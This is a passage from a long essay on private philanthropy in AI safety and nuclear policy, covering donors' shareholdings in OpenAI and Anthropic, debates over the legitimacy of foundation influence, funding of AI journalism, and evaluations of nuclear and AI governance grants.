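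If the OpenAI Foundation lost $28 billion, it would cost AI safety groups less than 15 years of income, because the foundation funds many other causes and spends only a small part of its assets each year. If it gave away 10 per cent annually, the loss would reduce its total giving by $2.8 billion a year. That is still more than the whole AI safety field expects to receive in 2026, so a foundation that wanted to protect its budget would have a strong reason to oppose the rule.

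A foundation that cared only about its mission might accept the strict rule. Its directors do not keep the money, so they should support the rule if it would do more good than $28 billion in grants. The OpenAI Foundation has so far committed less than 1 per cent of its assets, so the last $28 billion might do no good for decades. By this reasoning, losing it would do little harm to the mission. But the people who run foundations may enjoy controlling a large one, and directors who also help run the company must consider its growth.

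Anthropic's fund has an additional reason to care about the share price. The company's board may give the fund another 2 per cent of the company for every 50 per cent rise above a baseline. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the offering price of $83, so the board could first add shares at about $124.50. On 3 December the shares briefly reached $123.18. A rule that kept them just below the threshold could deprive the fund of about 340 million extra shares, worth some $42 billion. But the board does not have to add the shares, and Anthropic has not yet explained exactly how it will measure the rise.

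Share prices also move a great deal without any new rule. Anthropic's fell to $73.85 in late November and closed at $106.45 the following Monday, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The fund gained almost $28 billion in about a week. The effect of a modest regulation is hard to separate from swings that large, so an owner can't easily tell what a particular rule would cost.

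Some rules would make a donor's shares in an AI company more valuable. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to afford an expensive licensing system that smaller competitors could not. Because shareholders have an incentive to support rules that burden rivals more than their own company, a donor's support for regulation does not prove that the donor has overcome the conflict of interest. Support for a rule that clearly hurt the donor's company, such as a pause in training its next model, would be better evidence.

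### Ways to limit the conflict

The simplest remedy is to sell the shares. The Ford Foundation took about two decades to sell its shares in Ford and ended up with investments in many industries. If the OpenAI Foundation sold half its shares and bought government bonds, a 20 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation $14 billion instead of $28 billion. A fund that tracks the stock market would protect it less, because the fund would hold shares in companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, which also depend on AI. The foundation's power to appoint OpenAI's board comes from special voting rights, so it could sell ordinary shares without giving up control.

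Selling shares can be costly, because a very large sale may push the price down and an early sale misses later gains. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, a small fraction of what they would fetch now. Donors who expect AI companies to keep growing can argue that holding the shares will pay for more good work later. This argument is serious for a charity that fights malaria but much weaker for one that funds AI governance, because its advice could affect the companies' growth and the most important decisions about AI may come before the charity sells.

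Since 1969, American law has generally barred a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20 per cent of a company's voting shares. The rule does not cover public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its taxes as one.

Independent trustees who control something important can help even if a foundation keeps its shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are not allowed to directly own the company's stock, appoints a majority of the company's board. But the founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters that shareholders decide. Sataua points out that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still take part in casting that vote. The founders' pledges would therefore not necessarily reduce their power.

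OpenAI's foundation and company are less separate. When the company completed its restructuring in October 2025, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. As a condition of the deal, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. That rule is valuable in principle, but outsiders rarely see how directors reach a decision, and directors can honestly persuade themselves that what is good for the company is good for the mission.

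A cleaner solution would be for the foundation to give cash permanently to a separate body with its own trustees and no AI shares. With a 5 per cent annual payout, an endowment of $10 billion, about 6 per cent of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025, could provide $500 million a year, more than Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Evaluators and critics of OpenAI could then apply for money that the company couldn't withdraw and a fall in its share price wouldn't reduce. The foundation would lose its say over the grants, which may be why donors seldom do this.

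Disclosure is easier than either remedy, but it does not remove the bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), the psychologist Daylian Cain and two colleagues asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount their advice enough. The experiment is a good reason not to treat disclosure as a sufficient safeguard, although guessing the value of coins is very different from writing AI policy, and a think tank has a reputation to protect.

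Disclosure would still help outsiders check the other safeguards. Donors who fund AI policy work could publish which AI companies they own shares in, roughly how much the shares are worth, and when they plan to sell. Moskovitz and Tuna have not named the nonprofit that now holds their Anthropic shares, so the public cannot find out who controls it or whether it intends to sell.

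## Whether private funders have a right to this influence

A donor with no shares in any AI company can still change policies that affect people who never agreed to the donor's influence. Avoiding conflicts of interest therefore does not settle whether donors should have this influence.

Legitimacy here means a right to influence a decision, which people should respect even if they would have decided differently. Accountability means having to answer to others who can penalize the funder or take away its power. A funder can be useful without having either. NTI's $5 million helped remove bomb-grade uranium from Belgrade with the Yugoslav government's agreement. If NTI had bribed the guards and flown the uranium out in secret, the world would have been just as safe from it, but few people would say that NTI had a right to do so.

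### The case against private influence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions about catastrophic risk bind everyone.
2. People should have a say in decisions that bind them.
3. Donors influence these decisions, but nobody elected them and nobody can remove them.
4. Donors therefore need a justification for their influence that good results alone cannot provide.

Decisions about nuclear war or superintelligence bind everyone, but donors don't make those decisions by giving grants. Carnegie paid for the study that Ashton Carter presented in 1991, and elected senators then voted on the Nunn-Lugar bill. The argument against private influence therefore depends on how much donors' money influences what officials decide.

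The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings, author of *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, gives the example of the Gates Foundation in an interview, Wisehart's *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022). The foundation offered grants to states applying for federal education money, provided they followed its priorities for school reform. The officials presumably wanted better schools, but a rich donor gained influence over policy much as a campaign contributor might. Warren Buffett also attached a condition to his $50 million for the fuel bank. The United States could easily have refused, but a government that badly needs the money has less freedom to do so.

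Governments and companies, as well as donors, violate the principle that people should have a say in what binds them. Kenyans cannot vote on whether Russia uses its nuclear weapons or on which models OpenAI trains. Saunders-Hastings accepts that existing governments often disregard people's interests, so she does not want them to take over everything that donors now fund. But donors do not gain the right to decide for people just because a government fails to consult them.

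Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, disputed the claim that foundations are unaccountable. In Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, he defined accountability as "vulnerability to the opinions and potential control of others". He argued that foundations depend on their reputations and face tax inspectors and irritated legislators. By that definition, the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism made AI safety donors more accountable. This is hard to accept, because the officials attacked the donors' views without showing that the donors had broken any rule. American officials also don't represent the people in other countries whom the grants affect.

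Outsiders can check some of a donor's decisions much more easily than others.

| What the donor did | Who could refuse or reverse it |
|---|---|
| Offered money for a fuel bank | The IAEA's board, and the states that Buffett wanted to contribute |
| Paid for a study that senators used | Congress, which could have rejected the bill |
| Supported the campaign for a nuclear ban | Each government, which could decline to join |
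| Stopped funding nuclear work | Nobody outside the foundation |

Good results do not make up for a lack of checks on donors' influence. Saunders-Hastings argues that a gift can help people and still weaken their control over public decisions. Donors also choose which results to count. Ploughshares and Founders Pledge have such different goals that either could succeed by its own measure and still do harm in the other's view.

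### Carnegie, Ford and Rockefeller

The political scientist Inderjeet Parmar argues in *Foundation Networks and American Hegemony* that the three best-known American foundations worked closely with the American state from the 1920s onwards to build its hegemony. By this he means that the United States got other countries to accept its aims through a mixture of persuasion and coercion. The foundations worked mainly through networks of experts. According to Parmar, their leaders "rarely consulted those at whom their programmes of reform were targeted".

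Parmar and Yin (2021), in *American foundations, think tanks and the liberal international order*, add that these networks set the limits of "thinkable thought". One of their examples is the theory that democracies do not fight one another. Michael Doyle developed it in research supported by a Ford Foundation grant of more than $400,000, made between 1979 and 1982. The Clinton administration later used the theory to justify American intervention abroad.

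The example is better evidence of influence than of intention. Parmar and Yin acknowledge that Doyle knew democracies could be eager to attack undemocratic states, and Ford could hardly have known in 1979 what a president elected in 1992 would do with the idea. A critical review of Parmar's book *Foundations of the American Century* in Times Higher Education (2012) makes a similar objection. The foundations supported scholars with a wide range of views, and the reviewer thinks Parmar is too quick to infer a deliberate plan for American dominance from that record.

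Sackley (2014), in *The Power Elite*, agrees that the foundations used their wealth to choose which visions of economic development received support. But she criticises Parmar for treating the foundations as unchanging and for neglecting what the foreign scholars wanted. The foundation network did not control events in Chile, where Ford spent more than a decade supporting centre-left economists. After the 1973 coup, the new regime persecuted some of them and gave power to free-market economists trained in Chicago.

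These criticisms weaken Parmar's account of the foundations' motives and power, but not his complaint that they seldom consulted the people affected. His work also makes successes such as the Nunn-Lugar Act look less clear-cut. William Perry, one of the experts behind that law, belonged to the Harvard centre whose journal promoted the democratic peace theory. Carnegie can cite such connections as good preparation, and Parmar as evidence of a closed elite.

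### Arguments for private influence

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, agrees that foundations are plutocratic but defends them. According to Stanford PACS's *Just Giving*, a summary of his book of that name, foundations should aim for "discovery", meaning long-term innovations that help democracies experiment. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, a reply to his critics, Reich argues that foundations can take a longer view than public funders because politicians have less power over them. His examples of political interference include a Senate vote to end nearly all National Science Foundation support for political science.

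Reich defends foundations partly by arguing that their ideas for public policy serve democracy if those ideas "come to win the approval of citizens and public officials". He admits he does not know whether foundations produce enough such ideas to deserve their tax advantages.

The seismic stations in Kazakhstan pass the test fairly well. The NRDC tried something the American government had declined to try, and officials could accept or ignore the results. Campaigns for worldwide rules are harder to defend as experiments, because nobody can run a small trial of a global ban on superintelligence the way a school can try a new curriculum and drop it. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, as some donors believe, citizens will also have little time to judge the donors' ideas.

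Reich worries little about the size of foundations because public budgets are much larger. When he wrote, the Gates Foundation gave about $3 billion a year, while American public spending on schools exceeded $600 billion. Two other contributors to the debate wanted to cap a foundation's assets at $5 billion or $15 billion. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's shares were worth more than nine times the higher cap. Reich's comparison is also less reassuring for AI safety, where Coefficient Giving gave far more in 2025 than Britain's public alignment programme has given in total.

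Donors argue that they should back causes that lack majority support. Cari Tuna agrees with Berger on this in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, because donors do not have to answer to voters or shareholders. This is a good reason to let them fund unpopular research, since a minority that cannot develop its case is unlikely to persuade anyone, but it is a weak argument for letting them obtain a binding rule that most people oppose.

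The argument may also be out of date for AI. Most Americans in the Politico poll taken during the campaign against effective altruism already saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Donors who share the majority's fears have a better claim to be heard, but it is harder for them to argue that only philanthropy will take up the cause.

Kramer also argues that the real problem is wealth. Rich individuals can spend money on policy without disclosing it, and they are not bound by foundations' limits on lobbying. If foundations withdrew from these debates, states would still promote their own interests, and weapons contractors and AI companies would still pay for think tanks and political campaigns. This is a strong argument against silencing foundations, but it does not show how much influence they should have. It is also weaker for donors who own part of the industry they are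 supposed to counterbalance.

### Ten million dollars for AI journalism

Journalism is a hard case because both sides of the argument rely on it to scrutinise foundations, but some of the largest AI donors now help to pay for it. Kramer thinks public scrutiny keeps foundations accountable, and Reich wants much more of it from the media.

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, promised to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). The first grants went to the American public broadcaster NPR, which received $480,000 for a video podcast, *Machine Gods*, and $250,000 for its "Power and Influence" desk. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the centre had committed only about $400,000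 in grants over the previous four years.

The centre has received about $26 million since 2022, 89 per cent of it from Coefficient and 8 per cent from Jaan Tallinn, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. The centre says it has firewalls between its donors and its work, and between itself and the newsrooms it supports. It also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

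The centre's record partly supports its claim of independence. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that its fellows have written critically about both OpenAI and Anthropic and sometimes positively about AI. But a firewall cannot remove all influence. The writer Stephen Downes points out that the centre has already exercised influence by choosing the fellows. The centre also affects which subjects get a reporter at all, at a time when many newsrooms cannot afford to hire one.

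Disclosure has not always worked. In 2025 a fellow at NBC News reported on OpenAI's legal demands to its nonprofit critics, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC added a note to the story after OpenAI complained that the institute was one of the centre's funders. The institute's $150,000 is less than 1 per cent of the centre's recorded income, so this connection was much less important than the centre's dependence on Coefficient.

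AI companies pay for journalism too. In September 2026 OpenAI committed another $10 million to AI fellowships in local newsrooms, half in cash and half in credits for its products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) discloses that OpenAI has helped pay for Axios's expansion into several cities. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, notes that technology companies often concentrated such programmes where they faced the most regulatory pressure.

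The Tarbell Center's grants do provide a counterweight to the companies' money, which would remain if the centre closed. But the NPR desk it supports covers politics, money and power, which should include the power of AI safety donors. The centre's stated priorities include reporting on AI companies and their political allies. It could answer its critics better by also inviting newsrooms to investigate Coefficient. Such reporting is possible, since the centre's own publication, Transformer, has criticised the insularity of the field Coefficient funds.

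### Groups outside America and Europe

American and European groups dominate private work on both technologies. No reliable total exists for the money that reaches groups in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, but the share looks small. Even the Astralis Foundation's call for projects on countries other than the United States and China lists no government from those regions. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, includes global representation among the gaps in AI governance.

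Countries that donors overlook may still have to live under the resulting rules. Governments that distrusted the fuel bank could at least object at the IAEA before its board voted. At the UN's new dialogue on AI, governments can speak but have no binding rules to vote on.

The nuclear ban treaty shows that a campaign with Western money can still gain wider consent. Most of the states that voted for it were in the Global South, and their votes gave the treaty a legitimacy that ICAN's donors could not have provided.

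Sending more money to the Global South would help, but it could repeat the problem there. Saunders-Hastings asks how gifts to another country change people's relations with their own institutions. If a Californian donor chose which think tank advised Nigeria's government on AI, Nigerian voters would have no more control than before.

Saunders-Hastings also warns against paternalism, which she defines as trying to influence people for their own good in a way that treats their judgement as inferior. Donors who give goods instead of cash often do this, but she makes an exception for goods that cash could not buy, such as vaccines in a country with little access to them. The regional pools of AI chips discussed in Barbados might be an exception for the same reason, if the receiving countries decide how to use the chips.

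### A donor whose forecast proved right

Coefficient began funding AI safety when most people thought the danger was remote. Alexander Berger told Smith that those early bets now "look quite prescient", with good reason. If Coefficient had needed majority approval, Redwood Research might not have existed to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Leaving catastrophic risk to elected bodies alone would mean losing some work of this kind.

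A donor who made a correct forecast should have its next forecast taken seriously, but it may not know what to do about the danger. Coefficient was also an early backer of OpenAI, and people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether helping that company made anyone safer. Tuna says that donors are "constantly making decisions you can't fully defend yet", and that some of Coefficient's science grants stalled or produced nothing meaningful. One famous success is therefore weak evidence that a donor has good judgement in general, and it does not show that other people have agreed to follow that judgement.

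### Possible remedies

Public grant records are the cheapest remedy, though they only let people criticise a grant, not change it. Manifund's database shows how much the Tarbell Center depends on Coefficient, and it lists gifts as small as $50. But a database built from public sources cannot identify donors who choose to remain anonymous, as one founding member of the nuclear consortium did. Newsrooms also vary in what they disclose. Columbia Journalism Review cites a survey in which 68 per cent of nonprofit newsrooms had a written policy on disclosing funders, while 72 per cent of for-profit newsrooms that had taken grants had none.

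Pooled funds involve more people in the decision, but they are usually other donors. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. Each member of the nuclear consortium still chooses its own grants. An outside panel would reduce donors' control much more than pooling does, provided the donors could not dismiss its members or reject its choices.

Saunders-Hastings would limit the tax deduction to unrestricted gifts, so that grantees could decide how to use the money. This would make it easier for them to disagree with a donor, but the donor would still choose the grantee. Tallinn's latest grant to the Tarbell Center, $807,000 in September 2026, was already for general support.

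Reich prefers foundations that spend all their assets and close, because he thinks established ones avoid risks to protect their reputations. Closing would also limit how long one fortune could shape policy. But spending faster gives a donor more influence in the meantime, and for AI the next few years may matter most.

Independent public funding could give citizens more control, because elected legislators would approve the budget. According to Reich, Saunders-Hastings has suggested public grants that citizens could apply for, with a jury or a lottery choosing the winners. For AI governance, experts would first have to remove unsound or dangerous proposals. That would return some power to experts, but no donor could influence the choice among the remaining proposals.

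Reich replies that public bodies already make such grants and that politicians interfere with them. An American fund for AI safety would now depend on an administration whose president has called fears about AI a hoax. Several governments could reduce this risk by paying for fixed terms into a common fund run by a board that none of them controlled. They would probably still not fund criticism of their own war plans, so private donors would have good reason to keep funding it. Donors have a much weaker claim when they pay for advice on binding rules. Governments that use such advice should at least publish who paid for it before they vote.

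## How influence is measured, and what evaluations found

Knowing who paid for advice does not show whether it changed anything. To find out, an evaluator has to separate what the grantee did from what happened afterwards, and ask what would have happened without the grantee's work.

Suppose a foundation gives a think tank $500,000 to persuade a government to make AI companies report serious accidents. Two years later the government passes such a law.

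| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What the grantee produced | Four studies and 30 briefings for officials |
| Outcome | The change that followed | The reporting law |
| Contribution | The grantee's part in bringing the change about, alongside others | The ministry copied its definition of a serious accident from one of the studies |
| Counterfactual impact | The difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant | The law came six months sooner and had a clearer definition |

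The foundation could truthfully report four studies, 30 briefings and a new law, although its grant only sped up the law and improved the wording. If another donor would have paid for the same studies, the grant made even less difference, and perhaps none.

An organization can contribute to a law without having any counterfactual impact on it. If two think tanks sent the ministry the same definition, both contributed, but the law would have been the same if only one had sent it. And if six groups campaigned for the law and each group's donor counts it as a result, the donors' combined totals will include the same law six times.

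### Why prevention is hard to score

A donor who wants to prevent nuclear war can only count the years without one, which reveal very little about whether the donor's work is effective. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent a year, the rough estimate that Founders Pledge cites, and a programme halves it. The chance of getting through ten years without a nuclear war rises from about 90 per cent to about 95 per cent. That would be an enormous achievement, but ten years without a nuclear war are almost as likely if the programme does nothing, so they are hardly any evidence that it worked.

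Evaluators therefore look for earlier signs of progress, such as a treaty, a bill or better relations between officials. Many people usually work towards each of these. Patricia Lewis of the British think tank Chatham House said in an interview for Onderco's study of nuclear campaigners that "unless you're some kind of egomaniac, it's never just you".

The people who know most about a grant are usually those who received it. Many of them hope for another grant, which gives them a reason to be positive when an evaluator interviews them.

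### Hewlett's nuclear grants

The California-based William and Flora Hewlett Foundation worked on nuclear policy from 2008 to 2014, making 128 grants worth $24.7 million. It then commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy ORS Impact, published as *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). The evaluators read 720 reports by grantees and Hewlett staff and interviewed 35 people. Fifteen interviewees were grantees and seven were Hewlett staff and advisers, so almost two-thirds had a direct tie to the programme.

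The evaluators asked where the programme had made a difference, rather than judging it a success or a failure. Their most prominent example was the New START treaty, which the US Senate approved in December 2010. Interviewees said that nuclear groups had previously published separate reports with little coordination or advocacy. Hewlett paid for communications training, and its money allowed the Ploughshares Fund to coordinate a joint campaign for the treaty. Many interviewees did not know that Hewlett had paid for this. ORS Impact calls the campaign a key factor in the treaty's approval, but thinks Hewlett's efforts were unlikely to be the only cause.

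The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so the campaign would have had to turn seven senators from no to yes to decide the result. The evaluation does not identify any senator the campaign persuaded. The campaign might also have mattered by helping to bring the treaty to a vote before January, when a more Republican Senate took office, but the evaluation does not examine this.

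The case that Hewlett's funding made a difference is stronger where few other donors were active. Hewlett was a main funder of nuclear policy work in Brazil and Turkey, where the evaluators say the field had been tiny or non-existent. It also paid the Carnegie Endowment to develop a code of conduct for companies that export nuclear power plants, and the companies adopted it. Interviewees described this work as unique to Hewlett. The evaluators also say the code discouraged some countries from starting nuclear programmes, but they do not name the countries.

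Hewlett set more than 100 policy targets, and its programme officers judged that over 80 per cent of grants met their targets. ORS Impact doubts that grantees' reports were candid enough to support this figure, because grantees who admitted failure could have lost their next grant.

The evaluators compare policy change to an iceberg, with a treaty as the visible tip and new skills, contacts and alliances below the water. Grantees at first told them that work on US-China relations had stalled, but when asked further, they mentioned progress towards a common language for discussing nuclear security. Counting these less visible gains is a fair way to assess slow work, but it makes failure hard to detect, because almost any group that fails to get a treaty will have made some useful contacts. The gains would be better evidence if Hewlett had named them as goals beforehand, as the evaluators recommend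 funders do.

### MacArthur's nuclear programme

MacArthur hired the same consultancy in 2017. The resulting study, by Gienapp and colleagues, covers 228 grants to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020, worth $100.8 million. MacArthur's first goal for the programme was for the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, institutions and habits of restraint that limit nuclear danger, to be stable by 2025. Its second was for governments to agree by 2030 to stop making the material for nuclear weapons and to eliminate their stocks of it.

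The evaluators graded progress as palliative if it made a decline slower or less severe, stabilising if it stopped the decline, and transformative if it reversed it. If the United States and Russia were abandoning one treaty after another, for example, delaying the next withdrawal would be palliative, keeping all the remaining treaties would be stabilising, and agreeing a new one would be transformative.

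The evaluators found that grantees' work on treaties and diplomacy had mostly limited damage. Grantees had developed many credible proposals and kept unofficial talks going while official relations worsened. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, MacArthur's grantees tried to keep European governments committed to it. One grantee said that "a slow death" of the deal was better than a quick one. But the evaluators found no evidence that the international nuclear regime was becoming stable enough for the programme to reach its later goals. The numbers of nuclear-armed states and warheads had not risen, but the evaluators could not connect either fact to the grants.

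The evaluators had analysts examine public statements by members of Congress, which provided evidence that did not depend on what grantees said about themselves. Nuclear issues made up less than 1 per cent of these statements between 2016 and 2019. The number of members who regularly discussed the subject online grew from 17 to 27, which alone would have suggested success, but most of the 27 took positions that MacArthur's programme opposed.

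MacArthur also paid for 18 fellows to work in Congress, almost all of them in members' offices. In the Congress that began in 2019, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. But, as with the Horizon fellows, offices already interested in nuclear policy may have been more likely to ask for one, and Gienapp and colleagues concede that they do not know how much fellows influenced members' actions. Comparing the same senators before and after they hosted a fellow would be more informative.

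The study's clearest results concern decisions by individual countries. One was the 2018 closure of an unfinished plant in South Carolina that was meant to turn 17 tons of surplus American plutonium into reactor fuel. Grantees had argued for years that the plant was dangerous and that the government could dispose of the plutonium in other ways, and officials confirmed that this work had shaped the debate. But the expected cost of finishing the plant had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, which might have been enough by itself to stop it. The grantees probably made cancellation easier by publicising the cost and offering alternatives. Congress then provided money to make plutonium cores for bombs at the same site, so the closure did less for MacArthur's larger goal than it first appeared to.

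Research on submarine fuel is a more convincing case of influence. American naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and grantees wanted Congress to pay for research on fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. Congress provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019. Congressional staff confirmed the grantees' influence, and the Navy had resisted the research, so it is harder to argue that the government would have funded it anyway. The research may still never lead to a new submarine fuel.

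MacArthur paid for the study, and the evaluators had been its partners for three years. Even so, they told MacArthur that they saw no clear path to either of its goals, and the foundation decided to leave the field soon afterwards. The study is therefore credible where it reports failure. Its praise for grantees deserves more caution, since grantees supplied much of the evidence. The evaluators describe their data as "a mosaic of truths" and admit that it is difficult to isolate the effect of particular grants.

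Missing these goals is weak evidence that the grants were wasted. The goals depended on decisions by presidents no foundation could control, and the MacArthur Foundation warns that applying the findings to the wider nuclear field would be "a misuse of this report". The grades also describe the direction of events, not how much a gain was worth. Delaying the collapse of an important treaty by two years would count as palliative but could be worth far more than a small transformative change.

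The same evaluators then studied MacArthur's final grants, interviewing grantees and outsiders between late 2022 and mid-2024. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports "good progress" in only one of four areas, support for the field's leading organisations. All of these grantees had tried to raise money elsewhere and almost half had found some, though most still worried about the future. Efforts to challenge the theory of deterrence made "some progress", although grantees and experts agreed that the theory had not fundamentally changed. The goals now concerned the health of the field more than the danger from the weapons. They were therefore more realistic for a closing programme, but meeting them is weaker evidence that anyone is safer.

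### What nuclear campaigners count as impact

Hewlett and MacArthur decided for themselves what to measure. In a study published in 2025, Onderco asked more than 40 people in campaigns, think tanks, universities and foundations what they meant by impact and whether they had achieved it, and their answers had little in common.

| Who | What counted as impact |
|---|---|
| Ray Acheson, a campaigner in ICAN's network | The nuclear ban treaty, which "wouldn't exist" without ICAN's lobbying |
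| Kudakwashe Mapako and Linnet Ng'ayu, African campaigners | Their countries' ratification of the treaty |
| Guy Feugap, a campaigner in Cameroon | Politicians accepting that nonprofits have a role in security policy |
| Oliver Meier, a German think-tank researcher | Making the human effects of nuclear weapons part of the German debate |
| Walusungu Mtonga, a student representative in the doctors' association that helped found ICAN | Being able to organise events and take part |
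| Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker | The potential to change something in the real world |

Mtonga's answer describes an output, while the ratifications are outcomes. Only Acheson, who took part in the lobbying, makes a claim about counterfactual impact.

Onderco concludes that civil society has "not really" been successful if success means directly reducing the risk that someone uses a nuclear weapon. It has done better at building networks and bringing new people and ideas into the debate. People connected with the ban treaty were delighted with their recent record. Many specialists in America and western Europe thought they had failed, judging themselves by arms control agreements that were collapsing. Funders were frustrated that they could not change policy, but pleased with the partnerships they had created.

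One explanation comes from the political scientist Keith Krause, whom Onderco quotes as suggesting that the easier a security issue is for civil society to work on, the less it is likely to matter for actual security. If so, a funder that rewards visible success will tend to move its grantees towards less important problems. The satisfaction of two or three dozen campaigners cannot establish this, but the possibility is a good reason to ask what a successful grantee chose not to attempt.

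Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for the study, so interviewees who hoped for its support had a reason to make their work sound useful. Interviewees also reviewed their transcripts before publication, which probably discouraged frank remarks about donors and colleagues. The main conclusion is still unflattering to the field Carnegie funds, though a different bias could have made it too negative. Most of the interviews took place after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and people who judge their work by the state of the world will blame themselves for events they could not have prevented.

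The interviews are good evidence of how campaigners think about success but weak evidence of what they achieved. The Hewlett and MacArthur evaluations used more kinds of evidence, but neither included a comparison as useful as the one between the failed Nunn-Aspin amendment and the Nunn-Lugar Act.

### Evaluations of AI governance grants

No funder of AI governance appears to have published an outside evaluation as thorough as Hewlett's or MacArthur's, although donors now spend far more on AI than on nuclear policy. MacArthur has its own AI governance programme, and the foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* says evaluation findings will be published as they become available, but lists none so far. In *Oversight to Advance a People-Centered Future with AI*, Sears and Castleberry, two of the programme's staff, claim that people who did not see themselves as a field in 2020 now form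 an "emerging, if fragile, ecosystem". This may well be true, but the release of ChatGPT would have drawn many people to the subject without MacArthur's help.

The closest counterpart on policy is the European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023). The fund supports European groups that work on AI and rights, and its report summarises what 16 of them wrote about their own grants in April 2023. The fund claims "tangible victories" because the European Parliament adopted the groups' positions on facial recognition, emotion recognition and predictive policing when it voted on the EU's AI Act.

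Some of the evidence for the campaigns' influence is good. Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, publicly acknowledged that the campaigns had helped bring facial recognition into the negotiations. But the Parliament's vote only settled its position for talks with the member states. The final law allows police to use live facial recognition in some serious cases, and its ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools. The groups therefore had less influence on the law than on the Parliament. An outside evaluator could trace each of their demands from the first draft to the final text, and check which ones the Parliament's parties already supported before the grants began in 2021.

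A small independent review covers the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund that is closer to AI safety and often supports individuals. The review is mostly not about governance. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched online for the results of 23 grants worth about $804,000, leaving out five others because of possible conflicts of interest.

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected and six did worse. Sempere found too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36 per cent of the money. The share that met expectations could therefore be between 48 and 74 per cent. Sempere's own summary gives a lower figure, 30 to 40 per cent. Follow-up enquiries showed that some grantees who seemed to have done nothing had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

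Even a good grade in this review may be weak evidence of impact. The fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and the average audience for a new video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

### When a forecast comes true

Coefficient Giving has published a more systematic check on its own judgement. Its staff often attach predictions to the grants they recommend, such as a 70 per cent chance that a group will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that by March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the funder's causes and scored 743 of them as true or false.

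Prieto used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Coefficient's average was only somewhat better, at 0.217. The staff's probabilities were about right on average, but the staff were not very good at telling which events would happen. Prieto warns that staff usually scored their own predictions.

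More accurate predictions would still not show that the grants worked. If Coefficient pays a group to hire analysts and correctly predicts that it will hire them, that doesn't show whether the analysts influenced a government. One of Prieto's examples is a prediction about Coefficient's own opinion, that it would want to renew a grant.

The same problem affects Coefficient Giving's largest claim about AI, that it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015. Alexander Berger writes in the same letter that people who expected very powerful AI soon have made much more accurate predictions than he did, but accurate predictions about AI progress are not evidence that a donor's grants worked. If two donors in 2015 had both predicted rapid progress, and one had paid for excellent safety research while the other paid for useless research, both predictions would have come true, because AI companies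 were going to build better models whatever either donor did.

Coefficient could test some of its claims more directly. Most MATS alumni work in AI safety, but MATS accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and many of the people it accepts would probably have found such work anyway. The programme could compare the lowest-ranked applicants it accepted with the highest-ranked it rejected, since the two groups should be similar. If 80 per cent of the accepted group and 50 per cent of the rejected group now worked in the field, the programme would have raised the share by about 30 percentage points. It would take a separate study to find out whether their work made AI safer.

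This method cannot test a campaign for a single treaty, since there is no second treaty to compare. But Coefficient's staff already estimate how likely an event is if they make a grant, and they could also estimate how likely it is if they don't. The difference is the counterfactual impact they expect. Coefficient could check the no-grant estimates against what happens after it turns down applications, provided the applicants do not find the money elsewhere.
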